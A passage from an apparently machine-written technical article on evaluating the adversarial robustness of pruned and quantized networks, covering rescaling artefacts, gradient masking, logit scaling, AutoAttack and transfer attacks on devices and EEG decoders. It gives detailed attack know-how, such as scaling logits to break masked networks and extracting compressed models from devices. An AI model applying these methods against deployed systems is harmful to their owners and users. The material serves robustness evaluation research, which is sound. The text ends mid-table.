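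The symmetry also holds in modern networks with pooling and shortcuts, as Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) describe in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. It fails for activation functions with a maximum output, such as ReLU6, which is capped at 6.

Engineers sometimes rescale layers before they quantize a network. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) describes the method, cross-layer equalization, which evens out the ranges of the weights so that a single step size suits all the channels in a layer. For example, if the weights going into a channel have a range of 8 and the weights leaving it have a range of 0.5, dividing the first by 4 and multiplying the second by 4 gives both a range of 2. This reduces the channel's distortion by three quarters.

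Nagel and colleagues report that equalization barely changed the accuracy of the unquantized MobileNetV2, which went from 71.72% to 71.70%. An evaluator who compared the vulnerability scores of the original network and its equalized, quantized version could therefore see a large change that the rounding did not cause.

Rescaling a network before compressing it can also change the compressed network. Gonon and colleagues randomly rescaled a trained ResNet-18 and then applied magnitude pruning. The rescaled network computed the same function as the original, but pruning removed different weights, and test accuracy dropped sharply.

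One proposed method ranks weights by a quantity that rescaling can't change. For each weight, the method multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path through the network that includes it, then adds up the products. A path with weights 2 and 3 has a product of 6, and so does the rescaled path with weights 0.2 and 30. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning at every pruning level tested between 10% and 80%.

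### What batch normalization changes

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization, which might seem to solve the problem because it puts features on a common scale. For each channel, it subtracts a mean *μ* and divides by a standard deviation *σ*, then applies a learned scale *γ* and a learned shift *β*:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{output} = \gamma\,\hat{z} + \beta$$

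During training, *μ* and *σ* come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network normally uses fixed values estimated during training.

If the weights before the normalization step grow by a factor *c*, then *z* grows by the same factor, as do *μ* and *σ* once they are recomputed. The normalized value $\hat{z}$ and its distortion therefore stay the same, but the distortion of *z* grows by a factor *c*.

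The scale of a batch normalization layer's output is also arbitrary. Multiplying the learned scale *γ* and shift *β* by 0.1 makes both the output and the value after the ReLU ten times smaller. The next layer can compensate with weights ten times larger or, if it has its own batch normalization, with updated statistics. A vulnerability score that uses values after the ReLU can therefore change even when the network's predictions do not. Only the values between the normalization and the learned scale have a fixed size.

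Normalized values often disappear before deployment because engineers usually fold batch normalization into the preceding layer, merging its multiplication and addition into that layer's weights and biases. A dense network with batch normalization and a quantized network without it may therefore have no normalized values in common to compare.

Batch normalization can make a network easier to attack, so adding it just to make features comparable would be a mistake. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained networks with and without it. Batch normalization raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 from 92.15% to 95.60%, but lowered adversarial accuracy under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25 from 29.24% to 9.15%. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) also rejects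 the assumption that batch normalization has no effect on robustness.

Benz and colleagues explain this by proposing that normalization helps networks learn non-robust features. They try to measure the robustness of features separately from their usefulness by comparing the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy. A cosine similarity near 1 means the gradient's direction hardly changes, which they treat as a sign of robust features. Rescaling a layer doesn't affect this measure, because it depends only on how the loss responds to the image.

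But the measure ignores the size of the gradient. In the two-input example, the gradient points in the same direction at every input from the same class, so the similarity is 1 for all three sets of weights. The measure therefore can't distinguish the classifier that resists every attack from the two that resist none.

### Distortion relative to feature size

The more direct remedy is to divide a feature's distortion by its normal spread. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of feature *k* over the clean test images, its relative distortion is

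$$r_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|z_k - \tilde{z}_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Multiplying the feature by *c* multiplies both the distance it moves and its standard deviation by *c*, so their ratio $r_k$ doesn't change. For example, a feature that moves by 0.4 and has a standard deviation of 2 has a relative distortion of 0.2. After rescaling by 0.1, it moves by 0.04 and has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its relative distortion is still 0.2.

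Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a measure of this kind in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, two years before Madaan and colleagues published their score. They argued that comparing distortion is meaningless if the scale of the features can affect the result, and that a penalty on unscaled distortion would encourage a network to shrink its features. They therefore used batch normalization in all their networks and measured the squared difference between normalized values. The mean *μ* cancels, so this equals the squared distortion divided by $\sigma^2$.

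They then added that measure to the training loss. The table gives the accuracy of their networks on clean images and under PGD.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST under PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.39% | 0% | 93.06% | 2.56% |
| Adversarial, single-step attack | 99.32% | 6.12% | 87.55% | 10.43% |
| The same, with the distortion penalty | 99.03% | 91.71% | 87.14% | 34.40% |

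The penalty reduced relative distortion and greatly raised accuracy under PGD, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A real drop in sensitivity should produce this pattern, but the CIFAR-10 attack used only 12 steps, and a longer one might have lowered accuracy under PGD.

Relative distortion can also rank networks correctly where the ordinary score can't. Suppose the two inputs from the earlier example are hidden features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an attack moves each by 0.2. The average distortion is 0.2 whether the network keeps both features or only one. The average relative distortion is 1.1 with both features, 0.2 with only the first and 2 with only the second, so the network that keeps only the first feature, which is the one that resists the attack, has by far the lowest value.

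The division has to be done feature by feature. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) instead divided the total change in a layer by the total size of its features on the clean image. Lin and colleagues used a similar ratio. Both ratios stay the same if every feature in the layer grows by the same factor, but not if the features grow by different factors, as in cross-layer equalization.

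For example, suppose two features both equal 1 on the clean image, and the attack changes only the first, by 0.5. The ratio for the layer is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the first feature shrinks by a factor of ten and the next layer compensates, the ratio becomes 0.05/1.1, or about 0.05. The network still computes the same function, but the ratio is less than a fifth of what it was.

### What relative distortion leaves unsolved

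Relative distortion is undefined for a removed unit, because its distortion and its spread are both zero. The natural choice is to leave the unit out of the average, since entering a zero produces the same artificial fall as before. Units that almost always output zero can instead inflate the average. Their spread is close to zero, so a tiny change in output gives a huge ratio, and a few such units can dominate the average. Reporting the median as well as the average would reveal this.

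The evaluator must also use the same clean statistics to normalize the clean and adversarial versions of an image. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) found in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that adversarial images shift the distribution of the values entering batch normalization, so the statistics from training no longer fit. Suppose an attack raises a feature by 0.5 on every image. If the evaluator normalizes the clean and adversarial batches separately, subtracting each batch's own mean removes the whole shift, and the measured distortion is zero even though the shift may have caused errors.

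A small relative change in one layer also doesn't guarantee a small change in later layers. Liao and colleagues tried to clean adversarial ImageNet images with a denoiser before classifying them. At a budget of 16/255, the denoiser cut the distance between the white-box adversarial images and the originals from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy on them fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. A different denoiser reduced the distance only to 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

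Liao and colleagues found that the perturbation left after denoising grew from layer to layer. In the top layer, it was almost as large as without the denoiser. An average over all layers can hide this growth, which is another reason to report each layer separately.

Quantization can also shrink or enlarge a change, because it rounds values. With a step of 0.1, values of 0.41 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the change disappears. Values of 0.44 and 0.46 become 0.4 and 0.5, so a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1. Lin and colleagues measured the relative change after the first convolutional layer of their Wide ResNet, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced it at small budgets but increased it at budgets above 3/255. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove these effects, and it shouldn't, because they are real changes in what the network computes.

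### Telling the three causes apart

An evaluator can usually tell why a score fell by looking at clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and relative distortion together. The table applies when clean accuracy hasn't changed and the evaluator compares the units that survive compression with the same units in the dense network.

| Cause of the lower score | Adversarial accuracy | Ordinary distortion of surviving units | Relative distortion of surviving units |
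|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | Rises | Usually falls | Falls |
| Removed units counted as zeros | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescaling | Same | Falls | Same |

Several causes can act at once. Suppose every unit in a ten-unit layer has a distortion of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Compression removes five units, and the other five now have a distortion of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the removed units are counted as zeros, the average distortion falls from 0.2 to 0.04, which looks like a fivefold improvement.

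Leaving out the removed units gives 0.08, so the zeros account for a factor of 2. Relative distortion has fallen from 0.2 to 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, a factor of 1.25. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the smaller features. The three factors multiply to give the fivefold fall, but only the 1.25 could be a real improvement. The factors are harder to separate in a layer whose units differ from each other, but the order of the checks is the same.

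Adversarial accuracy then shows whether that remaining fall matters. If adversarial accuracy hasn't risen, the margins may have shrunk along with the distortion, as they did when pruning removed the smaller weight in the two-input example, or the test may have used a budget too large or too small to show a difference. Comparing the dense and compressed networks' class scores on clean and adversarial images is a simpler check for a suspected artefact. If the class scores are the same, any difference in the networks' vulnerability scores comes from the measurement.

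Published scores rarely come with enough information to make all these checks. For example, Madaan and colleagues tested a suppression loss without pruning, and it halved the vulnerability score and slightly raised adversarial accuracy. Some of the fall in the score probably reflected a real drop in vulnerability, but smaller features could account for much of the rest. Ruling that out would require knowing the spread of each feature.

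The checks also assume that the attack works equally well on both networks. If PGD fails on the compressed network, for example because rounding makes the gradients misleading, adversarial accuracy rises and relative distortion falls, just as they would after a real improvement.

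## When is a low score only a sign of a weak attack?

A low vulnerability score can mean that a network resists attack, or only that the attack was too weak. An evaluator can measure accuracy and distortion only on the images that the attack found.

PGD fails most completely when the gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so each PGD step leaves the image at its random starting point, and the vulnerability score measures only how far random noise moves the features. Random noise is usually much less harmful than PGD. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, an ordinary Wide ResNet classified 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after random noise of up to 8/255, but only 1% after PGD with the same limit.

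A network's gradients can mislead an attack, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Quantization can cause it by rounding the activations or making the logits very large. An attack can also fail on a network with good gradients, for example because it takes too few steps.

### Why rounding hides the gradient

A rounding function looks like a staircase, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Computing a gradient means multiplying the slopes of successive layers, so a single zero slope makes the gradient zero for every earlier layer. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls this a false sense of security because attackers can get around it with black-box methods.

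A zero gradient would also make training impossible. Engineers therefore round the values on the forward pass but ignore the rounding when they compute gradients, a trick called the straight-through estimator. Lin and colleagues write it as

$$y = x + \text{stop\_gradient}\big(Q(x) - x\big)$$

where *Q*(*x*) is the rounded value. The software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient, so *y* equals *Q*(*x*) but has a slope of 1.

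An attacker can use the same trick. The substitute slope is wrong at every point, but it matches the overall trend if there are many rounding levels. With a rounding step of 0.1, for example, the rounded output rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 increase in the input. With one bit, the output has only one jump, so the substitute is probably a much worse guide.

Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because they stay fixed during an attack.

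### Why large logits hide it too

Even without rounded activations, a very confident network can give an attacker almost no gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, split the gradient that PGD uses into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = (p - y)\,J$$

Here *p* lists the network's probability for each class, *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *J* gives how much each logit changes with each colour value. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, *p* is almost equal to *y*, so the product is almost zero.

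Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 50. The probability of the wrong class is then 1/(1 + e⁵⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻²², and the gradient shrinks with it. Adding a change that small to a colour value in 32-bit arithmetic has no effect, so an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient leaves the image unchanged. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still get some direction from it, until the gap passes about 104 and the probability rounds to zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

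Now divide both logits by 10. The gap becomes 5, and the probability of the wrong class rises to 0.0067. Allowing for the division, the factor in front of *J* is about 0.00067, more than 10¹⁸ times larger than before. The correct class still has the higher logit, so the prediction hasn't changed, and the same is true for every other image. This is temperature scaling. With a scale factor *β*, the gradient becomes

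$$\frac{\partial L(\beta)}{\partial x} = \big(p(\beta) - y\big)\,\beta J$$

Only the attacker's loss uses the scaled logits. The network doesn't change, so an evaluator can use the resulting images to recompute its vulnerability score from the same latent features.

Gupta and Ajanthan tested the idea on binarized networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

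| Network | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD with scaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

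The fully binarized VGG-16 looks more robust under ordinary PGD than any adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Madaan and colleagues' comparison, even though it had no adversarial training. Scaling the logits lets the attack find an adversarial example within the budget for almost every image the network classifies correctly.

Their measurements also suggest how often the gradient vanished completely. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, they used the length of the signed gradient to measure how many of its entries were non-zero. The length averaged 43.9 out of a possible 55.4. If each image's gradient was either entirely zero or had no zeros at all, PGD had no gradient to follow for about one in five correctly classified images. That is close to the 17.91% of images that survived all 20 starts.

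The scale *β* must be chosen carefully, because if it is too small, all the classes become almost equally likely and the attack no longer concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. On an adversarially trained full-precision ResNet-18, a fixed factor of 0.1 weakened PGD, raising adversarial accuracy from 48.73% to 61.27%. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore set *β* from the network's gradients. One of their two rules starts from the average amount by which *J* stretches a small change, then keeps the probability of the correct class at least 0.01 below 1. This rule lowered the same network's accuracy to 47.17%, so ordinary PGD had overstated its robustness only slightly.

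Saturated logits also occur in uncompressed networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled-in ballot bubbles from empty ones. For each of 1,000 bubble images that a ResNet-20 classified correctly, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero, because the network's confidence had rounded to 1.0 for one class and 0.0 for the other. The task was so easy that ordinary training had pushed the logits far apart.

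### How binarized networks came to look robust

Confusion over binarized networks dates back to some of the earliest tests. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) attacked MNIST networks with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3. Their largest binary network kept 78% accuracy under white-box attack, while the full-precision network kept 17%.

They also ran a black-box attack, in which they trained a small substitute network on the target's outputs, attacked the substitute, and tested the resulting images on the target. This reversed the ranking, with accuracy of 39% for the binary network and 73% for the full-precision one. The binary network was easier to fool for an attacker who couldn't see its weights, which makes sense only if its gradients were misleading the white-box attack.

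Galloway and colleagues traced part of the problem to the logits, which were about four times larger in a small binary network than in its full-precision equivalent. When they added a learned scale factor to the hidden layers, white-box accuracy for the largest binary network fell to 16%, so nearly all of its apparent robustness had come from the scale of its values.

They suspected a second kind of masking, which would be harder to remove, caused by gradients that change abruptly from point to point. Some of their binary networks kept 19% accuracy after 1,000 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas full-precision networks had fallen to zero long before then. This result could mean either that the binary networks had fewer adversarial examples or that the attack had more trouble finding them.

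Two years later, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. SPSA and ZOO are gradient-free attacks that estimate a direction from changes in the network's outputs. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions, and ZOO changes one value at a time. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10.

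| Network | BIM | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights only | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 66% | 16% | 56% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 6% | 0% | 83% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 6% | 0% | 73% |

The fully binarized network shows clear masking, because SPSA breaks 50 more images in every 100 than BIM does, with the same budget and less information. Its clean accuracy was also only 79%, compared with 89% at full precision. A Carlini-Wagner attack lowered its accuracy to 11%, but that figure isn't directly comparable, since the attack minimizes the l2 norm and often changed single colour values by more than BIM's budget allowed.

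Against networks quantized to 2 and 4 bits, BIM works normally and ZOO fails. Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failure to the tiny change it makes to each pixel. Suppose that change shifts an activation by 0.0002, and the rounding step is 0.1. If the activation goes from 0.4400 to 0.4402, both values round to 0.4, and the estimated slope is zero. If it goes from 0.4499 to 0.4501, the rounded value jumps from 0.4 to 0.5, and the estimated slope is 500. Neither estimate helps the attacker. An evaluator who ran only ZOO would have concluded that 2-bit quantization was a strong defence.

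In Bernhard and colleagues' tests, 1-bit weights alone caused no masking, whereas in Gupta and Ajanthan's they caused a lot. This is probably because Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision, and their networks' logits varied about as much as the original network's. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer in those tests. They also found no masking in ImageNet networks that kept the first and last layers at full precision and added scale factors in between. Binary weights therefore seem to cause masking mainly when nothing brings the logits back to a normal size.

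Also in 2019, Lin and colleagues re-examined a published defence that passed activations through the tanh function before rounding them. They trained 2-bit ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD, generating the black-box images with a separately trained VGG-16. The tanh network had 71.03% accuracy under white-box attack but 61.57% under black-box attack. Accuracy is normally lower under white-box attack, as it was for the full-precision network, which had 50.51% under white-box attack and 65.58% under black-box attack.

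An attacker who has a network's weights can also use images made on another network, so white-box access can't make the attack harder. The tanh network's true adversarial accuracy is at most 61.57%, which is lower than the full-precision network's black-box accuracy. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, and its slope is only 0.01 at an input of 3, which probably leaves PGD with too little gradient to work well. With ReLU6 in place of tanh, the quantized network had 48.90% white-box and 59.44% black-box accuracy, and showed no sign of masking and no gain in robustness.

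Training can also cause masking. Lin and colleagues trained a full-precision Wide ResNet against the single-step gradient sign attack. It kept 94.18% accuracy under that attack, but only 51.65% when the attack images were generated using another network. Adding a random first step during training removed the effect.

### Error amplification and defensive quantization

Lin and colleagues wanted to know why rounding activations doesn't protect a network, even though rounding the colours of the input image helps. They measured the relative distance between clean and adversarial activations at each layer of a VGG-16. The distance grew with depth, and it grew faster in networks with fewer bits.

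Rounding in the first layer may remove most of a small perturbation, but each later layer can amplify what remains. If each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers enlarged a relative change by 20%, a 1% change would grow to about 11%, which would push many activations across a rounding boundary.

Their remedy, defensive quantization, keeps the perturbation small enough for rounding to help. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

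$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{T} W_l - I\big\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer *l* and *I* is the identity matrix. If $W_l^T W_l$ equals *I*, the layer leaves the length of any change as it was. The penalty pushes every layer towards that state, so that the network as a whole doesn't amplify perturbations.

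With 1-bit activations, an ordinary Wide ResNet had 42.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% under a single-step attack at 8/255. The strongest penalty tested raised these to 95.8% and 51.3%. The clean accuracy alone makes the method useful, since such a network had been hard to train at all.

The robustness gained from defensive quantization depends heavily on the attack. Under a single-step attack, accuracy was 39% for an ordinary full-precision network and 53% for a defensively quantized one. Under 10-step PGD with the same budget, it was 1% and 4%. The quantized network's gradients seem to be usable for attacks, because white-box PGD did far more damage than images made by running PGD on another network. The single-step attack was too weak to show how vulnerable the quantized network was.

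The transfer results are less favourable than the claim in the paper's summary that the method consistently improves black-box robustness. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, accuracy on transferred PGD images fell from 64% to 50%. The method did better when combined with PGD training, with white-box accuracy rising from 44% to 50% and black-box accuracy from 83% to 86%.

### AutoAttack and the pruning benchmark

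Many misleading results come from badly chosen attack settings, so Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients.

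One of the losses avoids saturation by construction. In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged. With this loss, ordinary PGD reduced Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights from 26.98% to zero. The ratio needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their ballot classifiers, which have only two.

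Piras and colleagues used AutoAttack to check the literature on adversarial pruning, which tries to remove weights without losing robustness. They surveyed 26 methods and counted 17 whose authors never tested them with AutoAttack, although their table implies 16. A few of these methods are older than AutoAttack. Three papers ran PGD with fewer than 10 steps.

They found usable code for 11 methods and set out to prune 168 networks, covering two architectures (ResNet18 and VGG16), two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers) and three sparsities for each type of pruning. Fourteen of the SVHN results are missing, mostly because some methods did not train properly on that dataset. All the attacks used an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and the full test set.

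The AutoAttack accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower than the PGD accuracies in the original papers. The table gives some of the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with unstructured pruning. TwinRep learns each weight as a product of two numbers, RobustBird finds a sparse subnetwork early and then trains it adversarially, and FlyingBird removes and restores weights during adversarial training.

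| Method and sparsity | Published PGD accuracy | New AutoAttack accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep, 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 points |
| RobustBird, 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 points |
| RobustBird, 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 points |
| FlyingBird, 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 points |

These differences are large enough to change conclusions. At 90% sparsity, TwinRep was slightly more robust than RobustBird under PGD but is slightly less robust under AutoAttack. In the published figures, going from 90% to 95% sparsity appears to lower RobustBird's robustness by 1.6 points, but in the new figures it rises by 1.3 points.

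The sparsities in this comparison don't always match, and the smallest difference, 1.7 points, is between a published result at 93.75% sparsity and a new one at 90%. More importantly, Piras and colleagues pruned new networks with the published code, so the differences also include any variation between training runs. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using PGD and AutoAttack on the same pruned VGG16 networks, and found drops of a similar size, so most of the gap probably comes from the attack.

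When all the methods were tested with the same attack, those that choose a separate sparsity for each layer did best. On CIFAR-10, only FlyingBird and HARP, which learns both the layer sparsities and the importance of each weight, stayed above 40% adversarial accuracy at 99% sparsity. Few of the papers had compared their methods with plain magnitude pruning. When Piras and colleagues combined it with a rule for setting layer sparsities that takes little computation, it reached 42.19% adversarial accuracy on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, ahead of several much more complicated methods.

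### When clean accuracy hides the damage

The benchmark's results for HARP on SVHN with ResNet18 also show how far adversarial accuracy can fall while clean accuracy stays high.

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.96% | 45.39% | 51% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 45.95% | 50% |
| 99% | 93.38% | 34.42% | 63% |

Increasing sparsity from 95% to 99% raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered adversarial accuracy by 11.5 points. An engineer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the smallest of the three networks.

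PwoA, which trains the pruned network to imitate a robust dense one, shows a similar pattern on the same dataset and architecture. Between 90% and 99% sparsity, it lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy and 13.1 points of adversarial accuracy. But adversarial accuracy doesn't always fall more than clean accuracy. Over the same range, HARP with VGG16 on SVHN lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and no adversarial accuracy. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, HARP kept both almost constant.

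Piras and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so an unlucky run could explain some of HARP's drop at 99%. Their results are generally more erratic on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, so they base their main conclusions on CIFAR-10.

### The best method depends on the budget

AutoAttack makes the test at 8/255 more reliable, but it still tests only one perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues ran HO-FMN on HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird to get full robustness curves, which show accuracy at every budget. They tuned the attack for each network on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and drew the curve from the rest of the test set.

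HARP is the most robust at small perturbation budgets, FlyingBird typically leads in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA leads at large budgets. For ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy is 83.4% with HARP, 80.7% with FlyingBird and 76.7% with HYDRA. HYDRA starts lowest but loses accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grow.

A ranking at 8/255 would therefore put FlyingBird first in most cases, even though HARP is better against weaker attackers and HYDRA against stronger ones. Adversarial training and testing both usually use a budget of 8/255, so a network may do best there only because its designers tuned it for that budget.

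### Checks that expose a weak attack

New claims about quantized networks still need testing for masking. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites recent work in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision versions, but notes that the researchers only applied existing attacks directly. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a defence designed to make gradients inconsistent between bit widths. An attack that relies on those gradients could fail even if the network is no more robust.

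The simplest check is to run the attack for longer. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the published figure is too high. Galloway and colleagues tried this on a network that drew some of its weights at random on every pass, so each step of the attack ran against a slightly different network. The network's accuracy was 71% after 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack and 38% after 1,000. If accuracy has stopped falling, the result is harder to interpret, because PGD stops improving both when it has found the worst perturbation and when its gradient is zero.

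Restarts help when an attack gets stuck in one place. Twenty starts lowered the fully binarized VGG-16's accuracy under attack from 78.01% to 59.26%, so the single run hadn't found the worst case. But almost all of the remaining 59.26% was still false robustness. Tuning the step size didn't bring the binarized ResNet-18 networks' accuracy to zero either, because a larger step doesn't help when the gradient gives no direction.

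A gradient-free attack should normally do worse than a white-box one, so if it does better, the gradients are unreliable. SPSA revealed this problem in the binarized network that Bernhard and colleagues tested, and Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.41%. Neither attack detects the problem reliably on its own. When the ResNet-18 had both binary weights and binary activations, Square Attack left 21.45% accuracy, more than the 8.57% left by ordinary PGD. An evaluator who compared only those two results would have seen no sign of gradient masking, although scaling the logits brought accuracy down to 0.03%.

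A transfer attack is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the target's gradients. If the target is more accurate under a white-box attack than under a transfer attack, that is a clear warning that the white-box attack is weak, as with the tanh network. The check can also support a claim that gradients are sound, and *AERIAL* (2026) uses it that way for 8-bit networks that classify brain signals. A failed transfer attack proves little, though, since the images may work better on the network they were made for.

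The last check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. With colour values from 0 to 1 and an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. As the budget grows further, a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. Mahmood and colleagues found that some of their ballot classifiers kept accuracy above zero even with no limit on the perturbation, which is possible only if the attack is broken.

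Raising the perturbation budget can also fail to reveal gradient masking. When Gupta and Ajanthan raised it on a binarized ResNet-18, accuracy fell as expected for a model without masking, although more steps and a transfer attack had both shown signs of masking. They attribute the drop to PGD's random start. With a large budget, the random start can move the image out of the region where the gradient is zero, but at 8/255 it usually can't.

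## Do attacks built on the original network carry over to the compressed one?

Attacks built on the original network usually carry over if the compression is mild. *AERIAL*, a September 2026 study of networks that read brain signals, compared adversarial examples made on a dense network with examples made directly on its compressed copies. In its main experiment, the dense network's examples did 96% as much damage to a half-pruned copy and 99% as much to an 8-bit copy. Older studies found that attacks transferred less well to networks with very low bit widths and to networks pruned heavily or during training.

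Transfer matters because many dense networks are public, so a company can download one, compress it and install it in a camera or phone. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, point out that an attacker can then download the same network, make adversarial examples on it and use them against the device. An attacker can also buy the device, extract the compressed network and use it to attack the dense network and any other products compressed from that network. But anyone who has extracted the compressed network can attack it directly, so weak transfer from the public network protects the device only while its weights stay secret.

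### Why the source network matters

A white-box result describes one network, while a transfer result also depends on the network that supplied the examples. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives this from the gradients. Let *g* be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and *θ* the angle between *g* and the source network's gradient. For a small l2 budget, the increases in the target's loss are approximately

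$$\text{direct attack: } \epsilon\,\|g\|_2, \qquad \text{transferred attack: } \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

The length of *g* depends only on the target, but the cosine also depends on the source. If *g* has length 4 and the budget is 0.5, a direct attack raises the target's loss by 2. Against the same target, examples from a source with a cosine of 0.9 raise the loss by 1.8, and examples from a source with a cosine of 0.2 raise it by only 0.4. A black-box vulnerability score therefore depends on the source as well as the target.

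The choice of black-box attack can matter just as much, as *Breaking TinyML* illustrates with a small CIFAR-10 network. The researchers sent 50,000 images to the 8-bit version, trained a substitute ResNet-50 on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on the substitute at 8/255. The resulting images cut the 8-bit version's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same procedure cut the full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%, so the two looked about equally vulnerable.

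They set these results beside an earlier group's query attacks on the same kind of network:

| Attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| ZOO | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square Attack, l-infinity | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5% | 7.7% |

ZOO and Square Attack use the network's class scores, and the 8-bit network looks far more robust than the original against both. Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label and breaks both networks, although it needs larger perturbations for the 8-bit one. Depending on the attack, an evaluator could report a black-box accuracy from 6.5% to 87.5% for the 8-bit network.

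The substitute attack worked almost as well on the full-precision network as on the quantized one, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The results fit a simpler explanation, that rounding interferes with some query attacks and an attack on an unquantized substitute avoids the problem.

### Transfer between dense and compressed EEG decoders

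*AERIAL* measures direct attacks and transfer separately on the same networks. The networks classify EEG recordings (electrical signals measured on the scalp) by which of four movements a person is imagining. The data come from nine people, with one recording session for training and another for testing.

The researchers trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, with three random seeds. They pruned EEGNet to 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity by removing the smallest weights across the whole network, then retrained it briefly. They also made 8-bit versions, quantized either after or during training. They report fewer comparisons for ShallowConvNet.

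The attack was 20-step PGD with five random restarts and an l-infinity budget of 0.005. The researchers standardized the signals before attacking them, so this budget is not comparable with one for images. The table shows that the milder forms of compression made little difference.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under direct PGD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, dense | 57.39% | 22.83% | 34.56 points |
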